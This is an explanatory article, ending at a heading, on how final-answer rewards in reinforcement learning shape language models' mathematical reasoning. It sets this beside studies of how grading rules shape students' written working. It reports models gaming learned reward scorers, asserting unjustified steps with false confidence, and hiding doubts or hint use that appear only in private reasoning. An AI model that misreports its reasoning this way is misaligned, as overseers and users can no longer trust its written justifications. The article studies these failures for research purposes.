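# Final-answer rewards in mathematics and hidden weak steps in model reasoning

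## What does a final-answer reward score, and what is a hidden weak step?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn by predicting text. Developers then train many of them further on mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, the attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the conventional setup, the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer, not on the reasoning the model writes before it.

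Researchers disagree about how final-answer rewards affect a model's reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding answers indirectly favours sound reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that current training gives a model no incentive to get the intermediate steps right, and they expect illogical jumps to persist in future models unless the training changes. The worry is that a model with no justification for a step will learn to assert it confidently and move on.

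### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with final-answer rewards. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 solutions to each. In mathematics, it had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple program could find it and compare it with the reference. The answer earned credit only if it matched. The training algorithm then compared the 16 scores for each question and adjusted the model to make solutions that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. A solution's standing relative to its group is called its advantage. The model could also earn reward for formatting, by placing its reasoning between two markers, but the reward did not depend on what it wrote between them.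 Over 10,400 training steps, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

The method's usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open family of language models. Other researchers had already used answer matching to train mathematical skill. The name distinguishes the method from training with a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict which responses people will prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a checking function. On school word problems, the function extracted the final number from a solution, compared it with the reference answer, and gave 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise.

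Checking a final answer against a known one takes almost no computing, needs no expert, and leaves little to argue about. DeepSeek declined to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored answers or individual steps. It had seen models exploit the scorers' flaws during long training runs, which researchers call reward hacking, and retraining the scorers takes a lot of computing. The Tülu team got noisier results when it added a reward model's scores to the answer check. Answer matching can fail a correct answer in an unexpected format, a weakness the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls brittleness, but developers can mostly fix this with better matching. Final-answer rewards spread fast, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher's view that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning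 on language models might have taken something from DeepSeek's model.

The check does not score the argument. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the hope that the model will also learn the intermediate steps through trial and reward. *VeriGate* (2026) grants that outcome rewards are hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy, but notes that they contain no direct information about which steps were useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies one remaining way the method can fail, which is that solutions can pass the check without being genuinely correct.

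### Three solutions with the same score

Take a small problem: how many pairs of positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² − y² = 15?

A complete derivation factors the left side to get (x − y)(x + y) = 15. Both factors are positive whole numbers and x − y is the smaller, so they must be 1 and 15, or 3 and 5. The first pair gives x = 8 and y = 7, and the second gives x = 4 and y = 1. There are two solutions, so the answer is 2.

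Now suppose the solver does the same factoring but at the end mistakenly gets x = 4 and y = 2 from the factors 3 and 5. This is wrong because 4² − 2² is 12, not 15. But the question asks only how many pairs there are, so the mistake doesn't change the answer, which is still 2.

A hastier solver tries some small numbers, notices that 4² − 1² and 8² − 7² both equal 15, and writes, "Clearly there are no others. The answer is 2."

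A fourth solver carries out the derivation correctly but counts each pair twice in the last line and answers 4. Wen and colleagues give every solution two yes-or-no marks, one for whether its reasoning is both accurate and complete and one for whether its answer is right. They define the reward as the answer mark alone.

| Solution | Reasoning accurate and complete? | Answer right? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
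| Complete derivation | yes | yes | 1 |
| Derivation with a harmless slip | no | yes | 1 |
| Jump with "clearly" | no | yes | 1 |
| Derivation with a miscount at the end | no | no | 0 |

If these four solutions formed a group in training, the reward would reinforce the one with the jump exactly as much as the complete derivation, and would penalize only the careful solution with the miscount.

The slip and the jump are both flawed-but-correct solutions, meaning that the final answer is right but at least one step is unsound or missing. Papers often call them false positives. The solution with the slip includes every step, but one is false. The jump contains nothing false but has a gap, a place where a step does not follow from what precedes it and the missing argument never appears. Here, the gap is that two successful trials do not rule out a third pair. The word "clearly" makes it a case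 of confident gap-skipping, which means passing over a gap in wording that presents the step as established. If the solver had written "I found two pairs and have not ruled out more; my answer is 2", the false assurance would be gone, but the gap would remain and the reward would still be 1.

Real models produce much the same thing. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, a problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The task was to find every n for which positive whole numbers a, b and c exist with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The model found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" showed no solutions for any n from 2 upward. The conclusion is correct, but the written solution contains no such examination. By the paper's own classification, this version of the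 model had not gone through RLVR, so final-answer training cannot be the only cause of this behavior.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model trained on final-answer rewards and sorted its solutions that had correct answers but flawed reasoning into six kinds. Some resemble harmless slips, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value. Others are right by coincidence, as when cancelling the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4. In others the model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the right answer, or divides by x without checking that x is not zero, or tests a few cases and declares a general rule. In the starkest kind, the "miracle steps" of the title, the correct expression appears with no derivation after confused or failed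 work.

### When leaving a step out is legitimate

The complete derivation above also omits the steps from x − y = 1 and x + y = 15 to x = 8 and y = 7. No reader would object, because adding the two equations gives 2x = 16, and both values follow from that. Proofs that spelled out every such step would be unreadable. The philosopher Hamami argues in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* that under the strictest possible standard, which counts every step without an explicit formal derivation as a gap, nearly all ordinary proofs would be full of gaps.

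So graders need a way to separate a routine omission from a gap, and the grader instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) offer a workable test. A gap is load-bearing when filling it would take something like a new lemma, a missing case or a nontrivial inequality. A grader who reports one must identify what remains unproved, not just write "not shown". "Clearly there are no others" fails this test because ruling out further pairs requires either the factoring idea or a bound on y and a check of every value below it, and that argument is most of the problem.

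The distinction is not always this clear. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had language models check olympiad proofs and separate critical errors from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. They concede that a minor gap may simply be a concise argument, and that their checker sometimes flagged steps no mathematician would call gaps. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, score a complete proof 1, a sound proof with omitted details 0.5, and a proof with a critical gap 0. How much a writer may omit depends on the reader and on what the problem is testing, so "Clearly there are no others" might be acceptable in a research paper where the equation is a side remark.

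### What it can mean to hide a weak step

Many models now produce both private working, in which they try things out, and a submitted solution for the reader. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used markers to separate the two. An argument or a doubt can appear in the working but not in the submission, and the reason may be innocent. For instance, Huang and Yang's instructions ask for a detailed solution without internal commentary or failed attempts. A model that follows them will omit its hesitations, though the instructions also require it to state at the start whether the solution is complete.

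Hamami describes the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps in human mathematicians' proofs, which is based on what the mathematician had in mind. In an inferential gap, the argument the mathematician had in mind is not a proof. In an untraversed gap, the mathematician has not checked that each step follows. An enthymematic gap is an ordinary omission, where the mathematician has the full argument but does not state all of it. These gaps can look identical on paper, and a model's "clearly" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the model never had the missing argument, had no reason to write it down, or had usable information that the step was weak and left that out. Only the last is concealment, and each explanation needs separate evidence.

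To show that the model never had the argument, one would want it to fail when asked for the argument directly, repeatedly and with ample room to work. It also helps to show that the model could have got the answer some other way. Mang and colleagues made their model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had earlier produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. (On AIME, 64 blind guesses would succeed about 6% of the time.) They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers from its earlier training data, which is plausible. But a model could remember an answer and also know the proof, so the test shows that a shortcut existed but doesn't show that the argument was missing.

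If a model leaves out an argument only because it has no reason to write it down, the argument should appear in its private working, or in its answer once the instructions or the reward require it. Huang and Yang told their models that a right answer from incomplete reasoning counts as failure, and that they should report partial results rather than submit a proof with hidden gaps. The first drafts on International Mathematical Olympiad problems were still mostly poor. Repeated criticism and repair eventually produced correct solutions to five of the six problems, but this process also gave the models more computing time and specific objections to answer, so they may have found the missing arguments only then. At least on problems this hard, asking for rigour was not enough to produce complete proofs.

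Concealment is the hardest to establish. It requires that the model had information about the specific weakness available as it wrote, and that it left this information out of the text. Arcuschin and colleagues showed models their own illogical steps in a separate conversation, and the strongest models classified them as clearly illogical. This is suggestive, but spotting a flaw when asked about it is easier than noticing it in the middle of a solution. A doubt that appears in the model's private reasoning but not in its submitted solution would be better evidence, and researchers have found similar cases outside mathematical proof. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its private reasoning but not in the visible answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with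 unanswerable questions about videos, found that one model had expressed doubt in its reasoning before 24% of the confident, unsupported answers examined.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether a solution would end in a wrong answer. The classifier was very accurate, while the model's stated confidence in its wrong solutions averaged 4.55 out of 5. They call this concealment. The result is only indirect evidence about weak steps, because the classifier learned from wrong final answers, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. In that training data, the solution that skips ahead with "clearly" would have the same label as the complete derivation.

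A pure final-answer reward gives a model no incentive to hide a weak step. If the final answer is correct, a solution that admits the step is unjustified and one that states it confidently both score 1. Hiding the weakness raises the score only when a grader reads the solution and deducts marks for visible weaknesses.

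## How do scoring rules change the reasoning that students write down?

Some physics instructors grade this way, giving the student the benefit of the doubt about anything missing. For *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) interviewed 30 physics instructors at colleges and universities in Minnesota and had each grade the same exam answers.

### Two answers of 1292 newtons

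In the exam problem, someone whirls an 18-newton stone in a vertical circle on a 65 cm string and lets go when the stone is moving straight up. Students must find how hard the person has to pull on the string at the lowest point of the circle for the stone to rise 23 metres above that point.

The stone's kinetic energy at the bottom becomes potential energy as it rises, so its speed v at the bottom must satisfy v² = 2gh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is 23 metres. The string must support the stone's weight and also supply the force mv²/r that keeps it moving in a circle, where m is the stone's mass and r is the circle's radius. For a weight of 18 newtons and a radius of 0.65 metres, the total is 18 + 18 × (2 × 23 / 0.65), or about 1292 newtons.

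Two of the student solutions reach this number. One has a diagram, names the physical principles and justifies its steps, but contains two mistakes that cancel out. The student misread the situation and assumed that the stone goes round the circle at constant speed. Mistakes like these would cancel if, for example, the student measured the 23 metres from the point of release, which would make the calculated speed there too high. The stone should be moving faster at the bottom than at release, but the student takes the two speeds to be equal and so gets the right value.

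The other solution is three lines of equations with no explanation. Each equation also appears, almost unchanged, in the explained solution. The student who wrote the bare solution may therefore have made the same two mistakes, or may have reasoned correctly and seen no need to write the reasoning out.

The instructors scored each solution out of 10, assuming the students knew how the instructors graded. Twelve scored the explained solution higher, 13 scored the bare one higher, and 5 scored them equally. Grading varied more between individual instructors than between types of college. Yet almost all the instructors said they told their students to show their reasoning.

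To save time in the interviews, the researchers had marked the errors in boxes so that every instructor saw them, which probably counted against the explained solution. In ordinary grading, instructors miss some errors, and one described deducting for these two "if I spotted those mistakes".

### Who has to prove what

Henderson and colleagues then analysed the interviews of the six instructors from the research university in detail. Five wanted to see reasoning so they could tell whether a student understood. All six were reluctant to deduct points without specific evidence of a misunderstanding. Five of the six tended to read correct thinking into a solution that did not spell it out. One was sure that whoever wrote the bare solution "had in mind exactly what I had in mind".

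Most of the instructors felt these inclinations conflict when they graded the bare solution. Instructor 6 could not tell whether the student was thinking or copying formulas out of a book, and gave it a 9. Instructor 1 thought it might well be perfect but found nothing to show that the student knew what was going on, and gave it a 4. Instructor 5 gave it full marks because "it doesn't say anything wrong and it doesn't say anything stupid".

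The researchers explain the difference by the burden of proof, the rule a grader follows when the work is unclear. A grader who puts the burden on the instructor takes points off only for explicit evidence of a mistake, while one who puts it on the student gives points only for explicit evidence of correct knowledge and procedure.

| Instructor | Score for explained solution | Score for bare solution | Who bears the burden of proof |
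|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | instructor |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | instructor |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | instructor |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | instructor |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | instructor |

The researchers inferred the last column from what the instructors said, and it doesn't fully match the scores. Instructor 4 supposedly bore the burden of proof but still scored the explained solution three points higher. Instructors 3, 4 and 6 required students to show their reasoning, so they took points off the bare solution even though they believed the student understood the physics. Instructor 3, however, took off many more points for the visible mistakes in the explained solution. Whether a student gains by explaining therefore depends on whether the instructor deducts more for a missing explanation or for a visible error. A student who took courses with instructors 4 and 5 would get opposite lessons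 about whether to explain.

Henderson and colleagues suggest that instructors either consistently place the burden of proof on students or base a large part of the score on the quality of the argument for the answer. Either way, the explained solution would earn partial credit and the bare one would earn little. They add that students would need to know the criteria, see model solutions, and have enough exam time to write an acceptable solution.

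### Why graders fill in what is missing

At large American universities, graduate teaching assistants do much of the grading, and they favour the bare solution more than their professors do. In *Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches*, Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016) gave the same two solutions to 43 new assistants. When asked to imagine grading a quiz, 28 scored the bare solution higher and 10 the explained one, with averages of 8.3 and 7.1. For homework the preference was weaker, at 25 against 15, and the averages were close. One assistant noticed that the student who wrote the bare solution might have made the same mistakes as the student who explained their work. This assistant took one point off the bare solution as homework but none in a quiz, where time is short.

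The preference is hard to shift. Henderson, Marshman and colleagues (2016), in *Instructional Goals and Grading Practices of Graduate Students after One Semester*, followed 18 of these assistants through a semester of teaching and a training course in which they debated these solutions. All 18 ended the semester believing that grading should help students learn. Their average score for the bare solution went from 7.7 to 8.3 and for the explained one from 7.0 to 6.6, but neither change was statistically significant. Some assistants did change how they scored the bare solution, in opposite directions. Six came to object that it gave too little evidence of understanding, and their average score for it fell from 6.8 to 5.3. Four others, who thought the evidence sufficient or made allowance for time pressure, raised their average from 6.5 to 9.8.

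One remedy is to give graders a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. Marshman, Sayer and colleagues (2018), in *The challenges of changing teaching assistants’ grading practices*, tried this with another 15 teaching assistants. Their rubric set aside 2.5 of the 10 points for naming the relevant physical principles and justifying their use. When the researchers applied it themselves, the explained solution got 6.5 and the bare one 4.0. The assistants, using the same rubric, gave the two solutions about 8.0 and 6.1 on average.

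A criterion for written reasoning achieves little when graders supply the reasoning themselves. Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues, in *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric*, attribute the difference in the bare solution's score largely to the points for explanation. Of the assistants, 73% credited the bare solution with invoking useful principles and 60% with justifying them, although it contains no explicit justification. One assistant who awarded the points recalled being a student who wrote just as tersely, and so felt able to tell what such students meant.

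Almost three quarters of the assistants wrote that the rubric would encourage good problem-solving habits. But about half found it too rigid or disliked taking points off a solution with the right answer. When they graded without it at the end of the semester, the scores they gave were roughly the same as at the start.

The same 15 assistants were stricter about quantum mechanics. In *Graduate teaching assistants use different criteria when grading introductory physics*, Henderson, Marshman and colleagues had them grade a brief and an explained solution to a quantum problem, both with the right result. The brief solution averaged 6.6 and the explained one 8.5, whereas the scores for the two stone solutions had not differed significantly. The quantum solutions differ from the stone solutions in more than difficulty, but several assistants brought up difficulty themselves. One said that she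 could do introductory physics in her head and assumed her students could too. Another assumed that if a student left something out of a quantum solution, the student did not know it. If these assistants are typical, graders fill in a missing step most readily when they find the step easy themselves, whether or not the student would.

Chemistry instructors vary in a similar way. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) watched 7 faculty members and 22 graduate instructors grade written answers to conceptual questions. Some kept to what the student had written, while others inferred understanding beyond it. Most were consistent from one answer to the next. This choice correlated with the grades that experienced instructors gave, but not with those that novices gave. Eleven of the 29 said they looked for something to give points for. One awarded a point for a single sentence about resonance and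 molecular stability, guessing that the student had picked it up from the professor.

Graders can also be generous toward work with visible mistakes. Herridge and colleagues cite an earlier study by Petcovic and others in which instructors inferred from a correct numerical answer that a student could solve the problem, even when the procedure contained errors. When graders do this, a student risks less by showing flawed work than the Minnesota scores suggest.

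### Do students respond?

All the researchers discussed so far studied graders. Henderson and colleagues argued in 2004 that students learn what instructors really want by comparing test scores with classmates, and may conclude that explaining their reasoning is dangerous. This is plausible, but they did not observe students doing it in their study. They rely on earlier work for the general claim that grading shapes what students do.

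In *Another reason that physics students learn by rote*, Elby (1999) surveyed 106 introductory physics students about how they divided their study time among concepts, formulas, real-life examples and practice problems. He then asked how an imaginary student, Diana, should divide hers if she wanted only to understand physics and didn't have to worry about grades. The students said Diana should spend more time than they did on concepts and real-life examples, and less on formulas. The median student reported spending a quarter of their study time differently from how they thought Diana should.

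Many students thought their own study habits would earn them a better grade than the habits they recommended to Diana. Of those whose habits departed most from their advice, 62% expected Diana to get a lower grade than they would, compared with 34% of those whose habits departed least. High achievers departed from their own advice about as much as low achievers did. These are self-reports, and Elby concedes that the format may have led students to exaggerate the difference. They also concern how students study rather than what they write down, and a student who crams formulas for a test might still write out every step of a solution.

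Students also form separate ideas of what a marker wants and what convinces them. In *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, Healy and Hoyles (2000) surveyed high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds. The students thought algebraic arguments would get the best mark, but for their own use they preferred arguments that they could evaluate and that explained something to them, and these were not algebraic. When they wrote their own proofs, they mostly tested examples, although most of them knew the limitations of doing so. Writers can therefore knowingly hand in an argument with a gap, perhaps only because they have nothing better.

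None of these studies changed a scoring rule and compared what students wrote before and after. A direct test would randomly assign students to different rules, explain the rules, give them practice, and then collect their solutions to the same problems. Marshman and colleagues' 2018 paper on rubrics describes an older experiment that partly resembles this test. The researchers matched students by their previous performance in physics, then required some to follow a systematic approach and let the rest work as they liked. The students who had to follow the approach did better, especially on complex problems. But the requirement was an instruction rather than a marking scheme, and the reported outcome was how well students solved the problems, not how openly they showed their weak steps.

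### Penalties for guessing and credit for "I don't know"

Some tests deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong one loses c marks, and a blank earns 0. A student who thinks their answer has probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) marks from writing it down, which is better than leaving a blank whenever p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of a quarter of a mark, this threshold is 1/5, the chance of guessing correctly at random among five options. With a penalty of a full mark, it is 1/2.

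Giving partial credit for "I don't know" raises the threshold further. If the admission earns d marks, answering gives a higher expected score only when p is greater than (c + d)/(1 + c). With c and d both a quarter, a student should answer only when more than 40% sure.

Both rules give a student a reason to hold back a poor guess, but neither penalizes a weak argument. The solver in the earlier example found two pairs of numbers satisfying x² − y² = 15 and wrote, "Clearly there are no others." If that solver is 90% sure that the answer is 2, answering gives a higher expected score than leaving the question blank under every version of the rule just described, and the missing argument doesn't lower the score. To score the reasoning, a rule would have to apply the penalty or the credit to individual steps, as some rewards for models do.

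The thresholds also assume that students can estimate their own chances and want only to maximise their marks. Real students don't always fit these assumptions. Paul, Webb and Chessey (2026), in *Missing Data on Physics Exams*, analysed years of records from an introductory physics course series in which graders gave a zero almost exclusively to blank answers, so writing something nearly always earned at least a few marks. Students left fewer than 2% of questions blank, but about 35% of students left at least one blank during a term.

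Some students may leave blanks on principle. Paul and colleagues quote a student from Chessey's dissertation who disliked writing doubtful answers for partial credit and said it felt "a little dirty": "You shouldn't be writing bullshit answers, but you have to." This is one student's account, and the researchers say they do not know why students leave blanks. Exams that are too long or too hard could also explain many of them. In 11 of the 108 classes, fewer than a tenth of the students left anything blank, while in 11 others more than 74% did. Whether a student left a blank in one course barely predicted whether they would in the next.

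The records do include two different penalties for a blank, because some classes used a percentage scale, on which a zero severely lowers the average, and others used a gentler four-point scale. After adjusting for how well students did on their other answers, Paul and colleagues found that students who left blanks lost about 0.3 of a grade point on the percentage scale and less than 0.1 on the four-point scale. Comparing how much students wrote under each scale would be closer to the experiment described above, but the researchers instead asked who left blanks and in which classes.

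### Marks for working

Method marks, which students earn for correct working even if the final answer is wrong, give them a reason to show their reasoning. For example, *How to take Problem Solving Tests*, a guide from Texas Woman's University, tells students who are running out of time to set up a solution plan for partial credit, even if they cannot follow through on the calculations. Such a plan honestly shows what the student knows and what is left unfinished.

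The same marks can also reward padding. Suppose that a correct line of working earns g marks, an incorrect one loses k, and the student thinks a given line has a probability q of being correct. Writing the line raises the student's expected mark when qg is greater than (1 − q)k. If graders never deduct for wrong lines, k is zero and any chance of being correct is enough, so the best policy is to write down everything that comes to mind. This policy works even better when a grader is looking for something to credit, like the one who rewarded the sentence about resonance. The student who felt obliged to write doubtful answers had evidently understood the policy. We can't tell how many students follow it from a single quotation or the low rate of blanks, since students may also write a lot because they know a lot.

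Raising k, the penalty for a wrong line, discourages padding but also makes it riskier for students to show their honest working. If k equals g, the reward for a correct line, a student should leave out any line they think is more likely wrong than right. If correct lines earn nothing because the answer already secures full marks, a line that might contain an error can lose marks but can't gain any.

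### Indifference and the pressure to hide

These rules treat the two stone solutions differently. An answer-only grader would give both full marks. Instructor 5 gave full marks unless a mistake was visible, and the rubric researchers gave credit for written reasoning.

| Scoring rule | Explained solution with two cancelling errors | Bare solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 10 | 10 |
| Instructor 5, deducting for visible errors | 7.5 | 10 |
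| Researchers' rubric, crediting written reasoning | 6.5 | 4 |

Under answer-only marking, the reasoning doesn't affect the score, so the student who wrote the explained solution would gain no marks by correcting its mistakes or deleting them. A student might still write less, but only to save time.

With instructor 5, the same student could have gained 2.5 points by deleting the explanation, which puts pressure on students to hide their reasoning. A student who suspects a particular line is weak can cut it, which is concealment in the strict sense, but a student who doesn't know where the weakness is can lower the risk only by writing less of everything, including sound steps.

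The researchers' rubric reverses the incentive for the explanation as a whole, since a student who deleted all of it would now lose 2.5 points. But a student who kept the diagram and the principles and dropped only the one line they doubted might still score higher, particularly with a grader who fills in missing steps. The pressure to hide a step the student knows is wrong disappears only when they would lose at least as many points by leaving it out as by showing it.

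## How often do right answers rest on unsound steps?

To count solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, researchers have to mark the answer and the reasoning separately. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two openly available models trained with final-answer rewards. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, includes 146 problems that ask for an answer rather than a proof. The problems come from the preliminary round of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and a collection based on an online problem-solving forum.

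Mathematics graduate students with competition experience marked the solutions, using the official solutions for reference. Each solution went through three rounds of review, each by a different marker. The markers counted the reasoning as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, so a solution failed if it contained a gap or a false statement.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
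|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| Online forum collection | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models got 80.1% of the answers right but reasoned soundly on only 39.7% of the problems, so about half of the right answers had a flaw in their reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to IMO problems had a sound derivation. IMO answers are often easy to guess from small cases but hard to prove. The markers attributed 34.1% of the dataset's flawed solutions to guessing and 59.8% to a broad category of logical fallacies.

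Thirteen is a small number. If a fifth of such solutions were really sound, a run of 13 flawed ones would still turn up about once in 18 tries. There is also a bigger problem with reading the result as a verdict on final-answer rewards, as Guo and colleagues do. Both models had that training, and the study has no comparison model without it. (One figure in the paper also needs care. The introduction gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions in the forum collection, while the results table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers there that were sound. One of these is probably a slip.)

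### Six kinds of flaw

Mang and colleagues also counted how often each of their six kinds of flaw occurred in the small, 4-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. They collected four solutions to each of 170 competition problems, and four annotators looked for right answers with bad reasoning. The examples below come from the instructions they later wrote for a model judge.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
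|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Rewriting log(x²) as 2 log x without first requiring x to be positive | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Getting a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Finding some solutions among small values and declaring that there are no others | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Solving a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writing x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
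| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a maximum occurs where all the variables are equal | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Losing a number's imaginary part when the question asks only about its real part | 15 |

Numerical coincidences and irrelevant errors are mostly false statements that do no harm. In the other four kinds, which make up 94 of the 131 flaws, the solution lacks an argument it needed. In a separate count, human markers found flaws in 152 of this model's 403 right answers (38%).

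Leading models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave four of the best models of 2025 one attempt at each of 32 problems and had people mark the results. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers (14%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (30%), 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 (42%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%).

These rates would presumably be lower on ordinary competition problems. The researchers picked the 32 problems because the small model had reached the right answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. That selects for problems whose answers are easy to reach without a sound argument. The o4-mini figure is also less reliable because the model wrote so tersely that the markers had trouble judging its steps.

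One of the problems asks how many pairs of positive real numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude found one pair by trial, reported some other attempts that failed, and claimed that the pair was the only one. The answer is correct, and the missing proof is short. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are equal. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, and equals it only when 1 = 2a, 2 = 2b and 2a = b, which means a = 1/2 and b = 1. Without a proof like this, Claude's solution has the same gap as the one that ended "Clearly there are no others".

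### Did the model already know the answer?

When a solution contains a miracle step, the model seems to have got its answer from somewhere other than its written reasoning. The blind-answer test described earlier supports this, because the right answer was among the model's top 64 candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of the others.

Mang and colleagues found evidence against two more innocent explanations. Easy problems are unlikely to explain the results, because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems at the first attempt, even with reasoning. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain them, because the answers in one test set, OlympiadBench, include formulas, intervals and functions, and the model's success rate there was comparable to its rate on whole-number answers. That leaves memory as a likely contributor, since all four test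 sets were public before the model's release and their answers could have been in its training text.

The candidate answers complicate the memorisation explanation. For a question whose answer is 468, the paper lists 13 of the 64 candidates, and 12 of those are multiples of 13. The question is about a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13. Remembering 468 would not by itself explain why the model ranked 312, 208 and 338 alongside it, so the model seems to have combined numbers from the question in plausible ways, though it may also have remembered the answer. The 63% for other flaws also shows that the model could often produce the right answer this way without a miracle step. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorisation correlational. A better test would change the numbers in each problem, so that no remembered answer fitted, and see whether the miracle steps went away.

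### What model judges find

Human marking is slow, so larger counts usually use a model instead. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude check 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Claude found flaws in 26% of the solutions with right answers. The researchers had not yet applied any reinforcement learning of their own, so flaws can be this common without that training.

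When Claude audited test solutions from a model given ordinary final-answer training, it found flaws in 8% of those that reached the right answer. Ye and colleagues do not establish that the two audits used the same problems, so the drop is weak evidence that the training helped. They also warn that Claude cannot fully replace careful human judgement of "subtle unsupported jumps", which are the steps at issue here.

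*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) is the most recent large count, though it covers shortcuts, which differ slightly from unsound steps. A solution takes a shortcut when it reaches the answer by a method such as numerical search, or a guess checked against the conditions, instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues audited 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Among right answers, the share that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. The share was about 21% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

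The judges flagged shortcuts in only 2.2% of solutions to textbook-level problems, but in 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers. Some models openly described their shortcuts, and one wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before trying a candidate.

Not every shortcut contains an unsound step. In one of the study's examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, got roughly 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes with the right product must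 be the correct ones. If the study's rates are used to measure hidden gaps, they therefore include some solutions with nothing wrong in them.

The researchers compared the verdicts of a panel of three models with experts' labels on 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds. This is true of the expert-labelled sample, where about 35% of the solutions were shortcuts, but with the same error rates the panel would overestimate the share of shortcuts wherever the true share was below about 30%. The panel flagged so few easy solutions that its error rates can't have been the same everywhere, and how they vary is unknown. The judging rules also partly explain the low figure for Gemini. No model judged its own work, so only two judges assessed Gemini's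 solutions, and both had to agree before a solution counted as a shortcut.

Ren and colleagues then told models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. On a hard set of mathematics problems, the strongest version of this instruction cut right answers from 50.6% to 37.3%, while models declined 27.3% of the time. Right answers without a shortcut also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so a little over half of the lost right answers had relied on shortcuts and the rest had been good solutions. If the models had already had proper derivations but no reason to write them down, the share of right answers without a shortcut should have risen. It rose on some competition problems but stayed roughly flat on the hardest ones.

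### Whole proofs in 2026

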